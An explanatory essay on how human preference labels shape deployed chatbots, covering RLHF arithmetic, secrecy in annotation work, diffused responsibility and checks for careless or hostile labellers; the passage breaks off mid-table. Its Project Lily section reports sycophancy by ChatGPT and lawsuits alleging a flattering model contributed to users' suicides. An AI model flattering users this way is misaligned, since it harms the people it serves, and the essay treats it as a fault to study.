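# Making data annotators aware of how their labels shape deployed AI models

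## How a preference label reaches a deployed model, and what the annotator sees of it

AI developers pay annotators to label, compare or rate data for training or testing models. A typical label is the preference label, which records which of two model answers an annotator judged better. Developers use preference labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. RLHF affects how long a chatbot's answers are, how readily they agree with the user, and when the chatbot refuses a request.

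Annotators usually see the answers they judge, but not what happens afterwards, including how their judgements affect the deployed model's behaviour. This feedback gap comes partly from the mathematics of training and partly from how companies organise the work. Someone who runs an annotation programme can change much about the organisation but little about the mathematics, so it helps to follow one label through the whole process to see where each matters.

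### From a click to a released model

A worker at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, told the Guardian that she receives a prompt and two sample responses, picks the response that better fits the guidelines, and rates it for guideline violations. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reprints the newspaper's report.

Suppose a user asks whether a business plan is sound. Answer A points out a weakness in the plan, while answer B opens with two compliments and mentions no weakness. The annotator clicks A. The developer stores the click as one row of data (the prompt, both answers, and the fact that A won) and pools it with other annotators' rows.

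From the pooled rows the developer trains a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score r. A score means nothing alone. Only the difference between two scores matters, through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

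If the reward model currently gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the predicted probability that an annotator would pick A is 1/1.37, or about 73%. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 2 would give about 88%.

Each training step compares the reward model's prediction with the annotator's click and shifts the scores to make that click more probable. The shift is proportional to the probability the model had given to the response the annotator didn't choose. A click on A was more probable, so it pulls the scores apart with a strength of 0.27, while a click on B would pull them together with a strength of 0.73. The formula has no term for why the annotator clicked B, so an expert who spotted a subtle error in A and a tired person who clicked at random have the same effect on the scores.

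Once the reward model is ready, the developer no longer needs the annotator. The main model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the main model close to its starting point, because unlimited optimisation of the score tends to produce badly written answers that still score well. With a penalty of weight β, the theoretical optimum multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. If β = 0.5 and answers A and B were equally likely at the start, the one-point difference between them becomes odds of exp(2), about 7.4 to 1. The trained model then gives A 88 per cent of the time, compared with a 73 per cent preference for A among annotators. These numbers are only an illustration, because real training stops short of this optimum and the developer chooses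 β, but RLHF can clearly strengthen a preference as well as copy it. A common variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and uses the same formula to train the main model on the pairs themselves.

After that the developer tests the model, often trains it further on other data, and releases it.

### Delay, invisibility, dilution and transformation

Four separate features of this process keep the annotator from seeing the result, and they call for different remedies.

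Delay is the most obvious reason annotators may not see how their labels affect a deployed model. Collection, training and testing must all finish before anyone uses the model, and by then the annotator may have left. Longreads (2026) published the account of Fowler, a screenwriter who took up AI training work and went through seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026, losing each one abruptly. People who work on such terms are unlikely to be on the same project when the model is released.

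Even if training took only an afternoon, an annotator who does not know which model her labels trained, or which company owns it, could not look at the result. She may use the finished product every day without connecting it to her work.

Each label's influence is diluted as more annotators judge the same pair. Imagine that 100 annotators judge a pair and 73 of them choose A. If one of the 73 changes her mind, the best-fitting prediction falls from 0.73 to 0.72. With 10,000 annotators, the same change affects only the fourth decimal place. Projects for OpenAI can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document obtained by Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. One person who has trained models for several AI companies told Cox of choosing answers at random, or deliberately choosing the worst one, while "not sure how much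 of a difference it actually makes" among hundreds of other raters. The fuller quotation in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* adds that the same person felt they were "getting paid to make AI worse". This is one anonymous worker, and the reasoning fails if many of the other raters think the same way. Dilution is also weaker for pairs with few labels. Most pairs in a real data set have only one label or a few, and a label on an unusual kind of question may be one of very few on that kind of question.

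Transformation is the hardest of the four to picture. A label on one answer changes the model's behaviour on other prompts, because training adjusts a network that scores every answer to every prompt. In a toy version, the reward model's score is the number of compliments in an answer multiplied by a weight w, which starts at zero. In the business-plan pair, A contains no compliments and B contains two. Both score zero because w is zero, so each has a predicted 50 per cent chance of winning. The annotator clicks A, and a training step of size 0.1 changes w by 0.1 × 0.5 × (0 − 2), which is −0.1. Later, another user asks for help with a wedding speech, and the main model drafts one reply with three compliments and one with none. The flattering draft now scores −0.3 against 0, and its predicted chance of winning has dropped from 50 to 43 per cent, although nobody labelled a wedding speech.

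A real reward model has billions of adjustable numbers in place of w, and none of them has a name like "compliments", so the developer can't easily tell an annotator what her click did. Her answer A may never appear in the released product. Her label reaches users as a slight general shift in the model's behavior, mixed with the shifts from everyone else's labels.

The training method delays and transforms a label's effect on the deployed model, and the size of the workforce dilutes it. Annotators don't see this effect largely because companies decide not to show it to them.

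### What companies tell annotators

Recruitment can leave annotators unclear about the work before their first task. According to a Guardian report that Casilli reprints, Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer in Texas, took a job as a "writing analyst" in 2024, expecting to write. On her first day she learned that she would rate and moderate text generated by Google's AI. A job-board advert for a *Content Reviewer* from Mercor, which recruits people for AI laboratories, offers $50 an hour for feedback that will "improve downstream AI training quality". The advert refers to "leading AI research labs" without naming the client.

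Job listings on the large data-work platforms often give even less information than that. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, reports on a year spent mapping platforms such as Appen, OneForma and Telus. Projects commonly had a nickname or a short description, without information about the final client. One of them, "Spoofy Doo", paid people in Egypt $50 to record videos that imitated security-camera footage. Workers who accept a task often have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Appen's terms forbid them to discuss confidential matters in chats outside the company's own channels. That rule keeps information from annotators as well as the press, because they cannot compare notes to piece together what they are working on.

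Intermediaries add distance between annotators and the companies that use their labels. Dias cites the Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations, a Dutch non-profit, which counted at least 30 data-work platforms in the supply chains of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon alone used 18. The sociologist Milagros Miceli told Dias that outsourcing is a strategy for disconnecting workers from the final client. Reporters who investigated Mindrift, a platform where gig workers refine chatbot answers, similarly wrote for the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) that the opacity was "by design".

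Laboratories may also withhold some information from annotators for commercial or methodological reasons. A rival could learn something about a laboratory's next model from what it asks annotators to rate, and an annotator who knows which of two answers came from the new version may favour it. These reasons justify hiding a project's details or the origin of each answer, but they hardly explain why annotators should not know, even in general terms, what kind of product the data will serve.

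The case that has drawn the most attention is that of Appen, an Australian company with a workforce of about a million people. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom, published its investigation in February 2026, and the full text is also available from the Pulitzer Center as *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026). The reporters saw contracts worth $17 million that US military agencies had awarded to Appen between 2005 and 2020. Three subcontracts covered language data for a "tactical language interpreter". One of these mentions the Rivet Joint, a surveillance aircraft equipped by Big Safari, a secretive Air Force unit. Two other military contracts mention Somali.

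Ismail, who had left Somalia as a child, transcribed Somali audio for Appen from a refugee camp in Kenya at various times between 2015 and 2018. The recordings were short and unconnected, such as a voice in a market followed by someone worried about security in the city. The platform concealed even the project manager's name. He and his friends asked one another what the work was for. Will, who managed teams of Somali transcribers for Appen, knew that some projects had military clients but did not always know why a client wanted the data. On one project he asked and got no answer.

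Retellings of the case claim more than the evidence supports. Dias writes that gig workers in Africa unknowingly aided the US military, and the Bureau's own headline makes much the same claim, but the body of the investigation says only that they may have. Nobody has tied Ismail's transcripts to a defence contract, and the reporters could not establish whether Appen's data helped to process intercepted signals, test a new capability or train a crew. The work was also transcription and speech collection, which is quite different from preference labelling. Still, reporters who had the contracts could not trace the data to its use, so a transcriber working from a two-minute clip could not have done so either.

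The practice extends beyond Appen. Five past and present African freelancers on Toloka, another platform, told The Continent that they did not know what their work was for. The Bureau had reported in 2023 that Toloka was helping to develop facial recognition software that the Russian government uses to track protesters, and some of the freelancers were shocked to hear this.

Annotators do get feedback on how closely their work matches the instructions, but it contains no information about the model. When Ismail made a mistake, he got the transcript back. On OpenAI projects, some contractors review and comment on others' work, although they are not allowed to tell a colleague why they suspect the use of AI tools.

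### Project Lily

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) gives the best current view of such work at a leading laboratory, drawing on leaked instruction guides, Slack channels and real prompts. Under Project Lily, hundreds of OpenAI contractors read users' real conversations with ChatGPT to improve its responses. OpenAI engages them through two other companies, Crossing Hurdles, which recruits them, and Mercor, which pays them.

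The annotator picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, which may include a whole conversation. She summarises what the user wants, then rates and criticises a set of ChatGPT responses. According to Clubic's *Oui, il y a vraiment des humains chez OpenAI*, she scores four responses from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and gives written reasons. This provides more information than a choice between two answers, but it also includes pairwise preferences, since four different scores imply six preference labels, one for each pair. It is not clear from the reporting whether OpenAI converts the scores in this way and trains a reward model on them.

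Much of the rating concerns the manner of a response. Annotators mark responses down for sycophancy, meaning unwarranted flattery or agreement, and for language that implies ChatGPT is human. In examples from Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, ChatGPT may write that it found some information but may not claim to know how something feels. Annotators flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise assess accuracy. One annotator called the work "very rote" and complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves.

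On the available evidence, these annotators do not learn what happens after they submit their labels. The stages that Cox describes end with the rating and the critique, and none of them includes news of the user or the model. Annotators must escalate conversations that raise safety concerns, but Cox mentions no reply telling them how such a case ended. The leaked material does not even identify the model that OpenAI is training, judging by *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, The Insider's Russian summary of the leak. OpenAI may brief some annotators in ways that the leak did not capture.

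Above some prompts, the annotator sees a summary of what the user has used ChatGPT for, sometimes along with where they live. The screen doesn't show any effect the responses had on the user. A user ordinarily receives one reply, so at least three of the four responses on the screen probably never reached anybody and had no real consequences to report.

Any harm from sycophancy comes later and outside the conversation. Several lawsuits allege that an overly sycophantic OpenAI model, 4o, contributed to users' suicides. An annotator who scores a warm and agreeable reply has only the guideline and her own sense of how the reply reads. She cannot find out whether such replies helped or harmed the people who read them, so she cannot use those outcomes to correct her judgement.

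### Where human labels still enter training

Human raters are still part of the process in 2026, at OpenAI and elsewhere. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it uses human review to improve its models. According to The Insider, it limits this review to users who have switched on the relevant privacy setting, and removes account identifiers first.

Other kinds of feedback have replaced some human preference labels. In 2022 Anthropic described a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model generates the preference labels for harmlessness by comparing pairs of answers against a list of written principles, while people still provide the labels for helpfulness. In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without preference labels because a program can check the final answer or run the tests. Laboratories seldom publish how much each kind of feedback contributes to a particular model.

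This division of labour leaves people to judge what no program can check, such as whether a reply is too warm or whether it understood what the user wanted. Project Lily fits that description closely. Buyers also appear to want judgements made by people without AI help. A Mercor spokesperson told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit the use of language models to complete projects. A model trained on AI-generated feedback still depends on human labels if the developer tuned the AI judge on people's preferences. An annotator's choice then reaches the user through one more model that she never sees.

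## Why annotators who see no effect take less responsibility and learn less

An annotator who never sees how her labels affect a model may stop caring about them. Even if she still cares, she may repeat a mistake for months because she never learns that it was one. Making people care more does not by itself help them judge better. Higher pay might persuade a bored annotator to read both answers about the business plan properly, but she still would not know whether people who received encouraging answers went on to lose their savings.

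Annotators who stop caring also tend to make different errors from those who care but don't learn. The first group may click at random, and random errors partly cancel out. A careful annotator whose habits nobody has tested repeats the same error, and if her colleagues share the habit, the errors become systematic. Careless annotators can make systematic errors too, for example by always picking the longer answer.

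### Control, awareness and many hands

Philosophers since Aristotle have generally held that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had some control over it and knew, or could have found out, what she was doing. Each annotator has little control over the released model because her labels are diluted among many others, and she knows little about it because clients and models are kept secret.

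Not knowing how the model behaves weakens an annotator's responsibility for the model, but much less her responsibility for the work. An annotator who clicks at random knows that she isn't making the comparison her employer pays for. Her ignorance also doesn't excuse the company if it could have told her how the model behaves and chose not to.

In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson described a "problem of many hands" in government: when many officials contribute to a decision, outsiders struggle to hold any one of them responsible. AI development has the same problem. If a chatbot flatters someone into a ruinous investment, the annotators can blame the guidelines, and the people who wrote the guidelines can blame the engineers who trained the reward model or the managers who released the product. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, the economists Klockmann,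 von Schenk and Villeval (2022) note that it is hard to trace everyone who contributed to an AI system's decision. They also cite the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who argues that the system itself cannot take the blame because it lacks consciousness, free will and moral reasoning.

When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to assign blame afterwards. People are also less likely to act in the first place when they believe others could act instead, which is known as the bystander effect. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané put students in separate rooms connected by an intercom and let them hear another student apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62 per cent of those who believed there was one other listener and 31 per cent of those who believed there were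 four.

The students could not see whether anyone else had acted, which is roughly the position of annotators whose contracts forbid them to compare notes. The comparison is limited because an emergency needs only one rescuer, so a student could reasonably hope that someone else had already gone. In annotation, a colleague's careful label can at best outweigh a careless one, which stays in the data.

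### An experiment on diluted influence

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval tested whether people behave worse when their choices make up only a small part of an algorithm's training data. They varied how much one person's choices determine the outcome, which is called pivotality.

The experiment ran online between July and September 2020 with students from Frankfurt. Each participant first did five tedious tasks, searching a grid of zeros and ones for a given sequence, so that everyone would feel they had earned the money at stake. The researchers then paired participants anonymously and made one member of each pair the decider. Economists call this a dictator game because the other member, the receiver, has no say.

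The decider made 30 choices, each between two ways of splitting money. The selfish option never gave the decider less than the alternative, and in many of the choices it left the receiver worse off. One randomly drawn choice set both players' pay for that stage. An algorithm trained on such choices then made a 31st choice by predicting what a decider would have done, and this prediction determined half of the players' total pay. The deciders knew all of this before they started.

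The researchers compared four groups, which differed in whose choices trained the algorithm and whose pay the algorithm affected. The last column covers only the games in which one option was better for the decider and the other for the receiver.

| Who trained the algorithm | Deciders | Selfish choices, all games | Selfish choices, conflicting interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decider alone, for her own pair | 34 | 70.29% | 66.01% |
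| The decider and one other, for both their pairs | 34 | 77.25% | 80.07% |
| The decider and 99 others, for her own pair | 29 | 79.20% | 80.27% |
| The decider alone, for a different pair | 30 | 70.89% | 68.52% |

Across all games, sharing the training with one other person raised the selfish share by 7 percentage points, and sharing it with 99 others raised it by 9. Where interests conflicted, both increases were about 14 points. If sharing the training had no effect, differences at least as large as the 7 and 9 points would occur by chance about 4.5 per cent and 2.5 per cent of the time, respectively.

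Klockmann and colleagues also estimated how much the deciders valued the receiver's money. When a sole trainer was better off than the receiver, she put a weight of 0.394 on the receiver's payoff and 0.606 on her own, so she would give up one point if the receiver gained at least 0.606/0.394, or about 1.5 points. Among deciders who shared the training with 99 others, the weight on the receiver's payoff fell to 0.253, so the receiver had to gain about 3 points for them to give up one.

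A change in financial incentives could also explain these results, and would be less troubling. A sole trainer's choices affect her own pay twice, once directly and again through the algorithm. When 99 other people also contribute, her influence on the algorithm's choice falls to about a hundredth, so she might take more money now to make up for what she can no longer secure later. In that case, her extra selfishness would be weak evidence that she feels less responsible.

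The group that trained an algorithm for a different pair makes it possible to separate the effect of incentives from that of responsibility. These deciders had no influence on their own later pay, so their incentives were similar to those of the deciders who trained alongside 99 others. But like the sole trainers, they alone determined what the algorithm would do to somebody, so they had a similar responsibility. If incentives drove the result, about 79 per cent of their choices should have been selfish. Instead, 70.89 per cent were, almost the same as for people who trained an algorithm for themselves.

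With about 30 people in each group, finding no difference between two groups is weak evidence that none exists. Comparing the deciders who trained alone for a different pair with those who trained alongside 99 others is more informative, because the two groups had nearly equal incentives but different levels of responsibility. They differed by 8.3 points, or about 2.3 standard errors based on the paper's figures, which is unlikely to be chance. Incentives are therefore a poor explanation, although a sample this small cannot rule out that they contributed somewhat.

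The result is moderate evidence. The team registered its sample size and hypotheses in advance, which makes selective reporting less likely. But the main differences are only just significant at the 5 per cent level, and some are significant only at the 10 per cent level after controlling for age, gender and field of study. *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2025), the version published in the *European Economic Review*, reaches the same conclusion and adds that effects on third parties do not explain the result either.

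### From splitting money to labelling answers

Comparing deciders with annotators is reasonable because both can gain by leaving others worse off. A selfish decider takes money from one anonymous partner, and a careless annotator saves herself effort and makes the model worse for its users. But the students had no supervisor and could not lose their jobs over a selfish choice. An annotator can be fired for clicking at random, and fear of dismissal may keep her careful even if she feels no responsibility.

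Most of the effect appeared with the second trainer, and going from two trainers to 100 made no clear further difference. If annotators respond the same way, cutting a workforce from ten thousand to one thousand would do little to increase their sense of responsibility. Giving one person sole charge of something recognisable, such as all the labels on a rare type of question, would probably help more.

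Everyone in the experiment knew that their choices would train an algorithm and how it would use them. The researchers stress that they studied the effect of pivotality among people who were already aware of this. The students who shared the training with 99 others had little control over the algorithm, and they chose more selfishly despite their awareness. Purpose disclosure, telling annotators what their labels will be used for, addresses only awareness, so annotators can still excuse themselves on the grounds that one person's labels hardly count.

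That excuse was fairly accurate for the student who contributed one hundredth of the training data, because the algorithm's choice affected only two people's pay. An annotator's share of the training data may be far smaller, but the model affects far more people. Suppose 10,000 annotators contribute equally to a model with 100 million users. Each annotator then accounts for one ten-thousandth of the model's total effect, which is as much as its whole effect on 10,000 users. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that ignoring tiny effects on very large numbers of people is a mistake in moral arithmetic. Training doesn't divide influence this evenly, so the numbers are only illustrative, but a small share of the data can still have a large effect.

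Restoring responsibility is also unlikely to eliminate selfish choices, since sole trainers still chose the selfish option in two thirds of the games where it cost the receiver money.

### What annotators give as their reasons

The anonymous contractor who told Cox that careless labels might not matter among those of hundreds of other raters gave almost exactly the excuse that the experiment studied. That excuse fits less well with the contractor's other statements, that they felt guilty about the work at first and sometimes chose the worst response to sabotage the models. Someone who thinks their labels have no effect has no reason to sabotage anything. The contractor may have held both views at different times, or may have adopted the doubt afterwards because it made the behaviour easier to live with.

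Klockmann and colleagues cite work on that second possibility by Roland Bénabou and other economists, who have studied how people tell themselves that their actions don't decide the outcome so that they can behave badly and still think well of themselves. The contractor's doubt could therefore be a cause of the careless labels or a justification for them, and we can't tell which from the account. In the experiment, however, the researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the dilution must have come first.

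Hostile annotators also complicate the case for awareness. If the contractor really wanted to damage the models, proof that individual labels matter could have encouraged more sabotage. A few annotators who are shown their influence will probably misuse it.

Another of Cox's sources, who appears to have lost a contract for using AI on training work for OpenAI, described feeling "no joy in the work" and no sense of contributing to society. This is closer to invisibility than to dilution, because the person said the work seemed to serve no purpose, not that others would outvote their labels.

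Other annotators give reasons unrelated to their distance from the model. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports New Scientist interviews with people who used chatbots to do their training tasks. One, under the name Alice, felt no guilt and blamed poor contracts that end without warning. Another, Carol, was terrified of losing her income, so she began by having a chatbot check her work against the guidelines and gradually put everything through it. She cared about mistakes, at least at first, and her carelessness grew out of a fear of making them, so seeing the finished model might not have cured it.

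A single account can show that a motive exists, and sometimes how it developed, but not how common it is. Reporters hear from people who are willing to talk, many of whom have a grievance, and people who have broken a rule have reason to make themselves look good. These accounts are most useful for deciding what to ask a whole workforce: whether people believe their labels count, whether they know what the labels are for, and whether they fear the consequences of an honest mistake.

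Some evidence suggests that many data workers think about what happens after they submit their work. In a survey of US data workers by the Communications Workers of America union, 74 per cent were concerned about AI's contribution to disinformation and 54 per cent about surveillance. About half believed they were training AI to replace other workers. General concern about AI doesn't guarantee that an annotator will compare the next pair of answers attentively, and some of these worries could turn people against the work.

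### Why practice does not correct the judgement

An annotator who cares about her work still needs feedback to learn which of her judgements were wrong. Experience usually improves people's judgement, but only under certain conditions. In *Educating Intuition* (2001), the psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished "kind" learning environments, where feedback is accurate and plentiful, from "wicked" ones, where it is missing or misleading. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century physician known for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The physician examined patients' tongues with his fingers without washing his hands in between, so he gave them the disease and took each new case as proof that he had predicted correctly.

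The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who had studied the failures of expert intuition, and Gary Klein, who had studied its successes among firefighters and other experts, had long disagreed about when to trust it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an intuitive judgement deserves trust only if the environment is predictable enough and the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. They call a predictable environment one of high validity, meaning that the cues a person can observe are stably related to what happens later. The online chapter *19 Expertise* explains that chess has high validity, while the stock market has low validity because share prices already reflect most public information. Learning the regularities takes long practice with quick, clear feedback.

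Preference labelling offers plenty of practice. A full-time annotator may judge thousands of pairs, although projects that end abruptly interrupt this practice. The validity of the cues varies with the question. A wrong step in a calculation reliably leads to a wrong result, so an annotator who can spot one has a good cue. The cues are much weaker when she must decide whether a warm reply will comfort a user or encourage a delusion, because the answer depends on a person she cannot see. Validity falls further when guidelines change. If a reviewer approves of a friendly opening in March and marks it down in April, the annotator has no consistent pattern to learn.

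Preference labelling falls furthest short on feedback. An annotator might prefer the business-plan answer with two compliments and no criticism because it strikes her as encouraging. If that is a bad habit, she would need to see some of its results to find out, and the feedback gap keeps her from seeing them. With practice, she may make such judgements faster without making them any better.

Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) describes a milder version of the annotator's position. Anaesthetists soon see how a patient responds to what they do, while radiologists learn little about how accurate their diagnoses are or what they have missed. But a later operation or test can show whether a radiologist was right, and the hospital could send the radiologist the result. For many preference labels, nobody has recorded an outcome that a developer could send to the annotator.

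The annotator is also unlikely to notice the problem. Kahneman and Klein warn that people's confidence in their judgements is not a reliable guide to whether they are right. Judgements feel easier as a task becomes familiar, whether or not practice has improved them.

Much annotation work asks for judgments that an annotator can get wrong and could correct. Project Lily's annotators must work out what another person wanted and whether a reply flatters that person too much. Even someone who judges answers to her own question may prefer one when she reads it and regret the choice after acting on it. But if a developer simply wants to know which of two poems people like, an annotator has nothing to correct, because she cannot be wrong about her own preference.

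Employers can avoid part of the problem by hiring people who developed their skill elsewhere. Mercor told Cox that it hires its experts for their expertise and judgement. A doctor who labels medical answers has seen patients recover or fail to recover, so she can recognise bad medical advice without feedback on the model. But her clinical experience doesn't teach her how a patient will react to a chatbot's tone, or how her labels will affect the model's answers to questions outside medicine.

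Even perfect feedback on individual cases might not be enough for annotators to learn which answers work better. Suppose a flattering answer leads to a bad outcome for 12 per cent of users and a plain answer for 10 per cent. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, an annotator would need to follow about 3,800 users for each type of answer. No one can do this from memory, but a developer with records of many conversations could. When outcomes are this noisy, annotators will learn more from a summary of many cases than from a few vivid ones.

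### Quotas and scores as a rival explanation

Some researchers trace problems with annotation to how clients and managers measure and control the work. In *Making Data Work Count*, Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) report on visits to two outsourcing centres in smaller Indian cities and towns between June and August 2022. The centres employed local graduates to build training data, check model outputs and correct AI systems' errors in real time. The researchers found a pervasive assumption that managers could run everything by numbers, including working time, quality and each worker's performance. Clients used these numbers to decide what the work was worth, leaving annotators little discretion. The researchers conclude that this system pushes people to behave more like machines and gives machines little opportunity to learn from people.

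Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) reach a related conclusion in *Whose AI Dream?*, based on interviews in India with 25 annotators, 10 industry experts and 12 AI practitioners. They found that the interests, priorities and values of people higher up dictate annotators' work. The annotators hoped for well-being, a career and an active part in building AI. Ding Wang of Google Research is an author of both studies, so they are not fully independent.

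If this explanation is right, showing annotators the finished model might not help much. Someone with a quota of 60 comparisons an hour has one minute for each, however much she knows about the users. The Indian centres offer a hint of this. Some of their staff corrected AI systems while those systems were running, which gave them an unusually direct view of what the systems did, but their managers still ran the work by counts. Neither study measured annotators' engagement or the accuracy of their labels, and neither compared workplaces with and without heavy scoring. The studies are therefore better evidence of how clients control the work than of how that control affects the labels.

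The experiment with the Frankfurt students is evidence that diluted influence has an effect of its own. The students had no quotas or performance scores, and the rules for the 30 choices were the same in every group, yet they became more selfish when other people's choices diluted the influence of their own. Scoring systems may well add to disengagement, perhaps more than dilution does, but they cannot explain that result.

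Counting and distance are also hard to separate because distance encourages counting. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues draw on the historian Theodore Porter, who argued that people use numbers in place of trust when they deal with strangers. A developer that never meets its annotators, and employs them through two other companies, has few ways to judge their work except by counting it. The secrecy that keeps annotators from seeing the model also keeps them from discussing difficult cases with the people who train it. Such discussions could teach both sides more about what makes a good label than a score can.

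Scores also affect learning, because they are often the only quick, clear feedback annotators get. Under the conditions Kahneman and Klein describe, people should become skilled at whatever such feedback rewards. Annotators scored on speed will learn to be fast, and those scored on agreement with a reviewer will learn to predict the reviewer, who may know no more about the model's effects than they do. An annotation programme's quality scores can therefore rise steadily while its annotators get no better at telling which answers help users.

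## How to tell careless labels from honest disagreement

Suppose one annotator picks the business-plan answer that points out a weakness, and another picks the one with the compliments. One of them may have clicked without reading, or both may have read carefully and want different things from a chatbot. The developer stores the same data either way, so it can't tell from the disagreement alone whether either annotator was careless.

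### Careless, hostile and honest labels

Careless annotators make different kinds of errors depending on how they avoid the work. Always picking the first answer on the screen has about the same effect as clicking at random, provided the developer shuffles the order. Always picking the longer answer produces errors that add up instead of cancelling out. An annotator who copies a chatbot's choice passes on that chatbot's preferences. The contractor who told Cox about deliberately picking the worst answer is a different case, because finding the worst answer takes some attention.

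Honest annotators also produce conflicting labels. They may have different values or tastes, or read a vague instruction differently. Some have no view and make one up because the task requires an answer. These causes can combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), for example, proposes a classification in which an ambiguous text can lead different groups of annotators to systematically different readings.

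Most disagreement in preference labels could have honest causes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two public data sets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39 per cent of the pairs in one data set and 24 per cent in the other. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why. The most common reason was the length of the answers, which played a part in 38 per cent of the sampled disputes in one set and 44 per cent in the other. About a fifth involved a request that people could reasonably interpret in two ways. In 14 per cent of one sample and 24 per cent of the other, an answer contained a mistake that some annotators may have missed or thought unimportant.

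Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. But they inferred the causes from the answers instead of asking the annotators. If one annotator likes detail and another always clicks the shorter answer to finish faster, their dispute looks like a difference in taste. The study is therefore good evidence that honest disagreement could usually explain a dispute, but weaker evidence that it usually does.

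### Gold questions and swapped pairs

The oldest check is the gold question, a task with a known answer that the developer mixes in with the others. For preference labels, this is a pair of answers where almost anyone who reads both would pick the same one, such as a correct calculation next to one with an obvious error.

Suppose annotators must get at least 16 of 20 gold questions right. Someone who clicks at random has a 0.6 per cent chance of passing. A careful annotator who gets 90 per cent of gold questions right will fail about 4 per cent of the time, so the rule would wrongly flag more than 400 out of 10,000 careful annotators. The rule also passes some people who are careless only part of the time. An annotator who reads half the pairs and guesses the rest will average 70 per cent and has a 24 per cent chance of passing.

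Hard gold questions measure knowledge as well as care. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. One table required knowing an accounting distinction, so only 21 per cent of participants judged it correctly. A manager who used that table as a gold question would have flagged nearly four fifths of them as careless. Gold questions also can't be written for tasks where the right answer depends on taste.

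A developer can check an annotator's consistency without knowing the right answer by showing her a pair she has already judged, with the two answers in the opposite order, and seeing whether she picks the same one. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of how people and AI models evaluate answers in several languages, repeated 10 per cent of the comparisons this way. The human annotators gave the same verdict more than 90 per cent of the time on average.

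The table shows what to expect from each kind of annotator on both checks, assuming the right answer appears first in half of the gold questions.

| How the annotator chooses | Gold questions right | Same verdict after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | About 50% | About 50% |
| Always picks the first answer | About 50% | 0% |
| Always picks the longer answer | Depends on how often the longer one is right | 100% |
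| Picks the worse answer on purpose | Close to 0% | High |
| Copies a chatbot's choice | Usually high | Usually high |
| Reads both answers | High | High |

An annotator who always picks the longer answer passes the swap check perfectly. To catch this, the developer needs gold questions in which the shorter answer is right about half the time. A gold score far below 50 per cent can't come from inattention alone, so it suggests that the annotator is sabotaging the labels or has misread which button means "better". Neither check does much to catch an annotator who copies a competent chatbot's choices.

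A whole workforce can also seem to favour answers for their position when it doesn't. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators leaned towards the second answer by about 5 per cent, but stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had separate ratings to check whether quality explained a similar lean. Their 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate computer science course, preferred the first answer in 43 per cent of cases and the second in 37 per cent. The same people also scored the first answers slightly higher when rating each answer separately, so those answers were probably better.

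Repeating items to check an annotator's consistency is fairly cheap. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that she doesn't remember her first label. At $0.50 a label, repeating 5 per cent of a 10,000-label job adds $250 to its $5,000 cost. The paper recommends at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which someone who leaves after a short project may not reach. Repeats also miss stable misunderstandings. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each will still label her repeated items consistently.

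### Response time

Two answers of 300 words each take about two and a half minutes to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. An annotator who chooses within ten seconds hasn't read both in full. She may have spotted a fatal mistake in the first line of one, so a single fast choice means little, but hundreds of fast choices are strong evidence of skimming.

Apart from such extremes, response time is a poor guide to carelessness. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between the time participants spent and their accuracy (r below 0.04), with an average of 55 seconds for both right and wrong answers. After adjusting for age, attitudes to AI and other characteristics, they found that longer times were associated with higher accuracy, so response time has some value. But an annotator can look diligent by leaving a pair open while doing something else.

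### Agreement corrected for chance

Many programmes judge quality by how often annotators agree, but the raw percentage can be very misleading when one label is rare. Suppose Ana and Ben each check the same 100 answers for harm.

| | Ben: safe | Ben: harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: safe | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| Ana: harmful | 5 | 2 | 7 |
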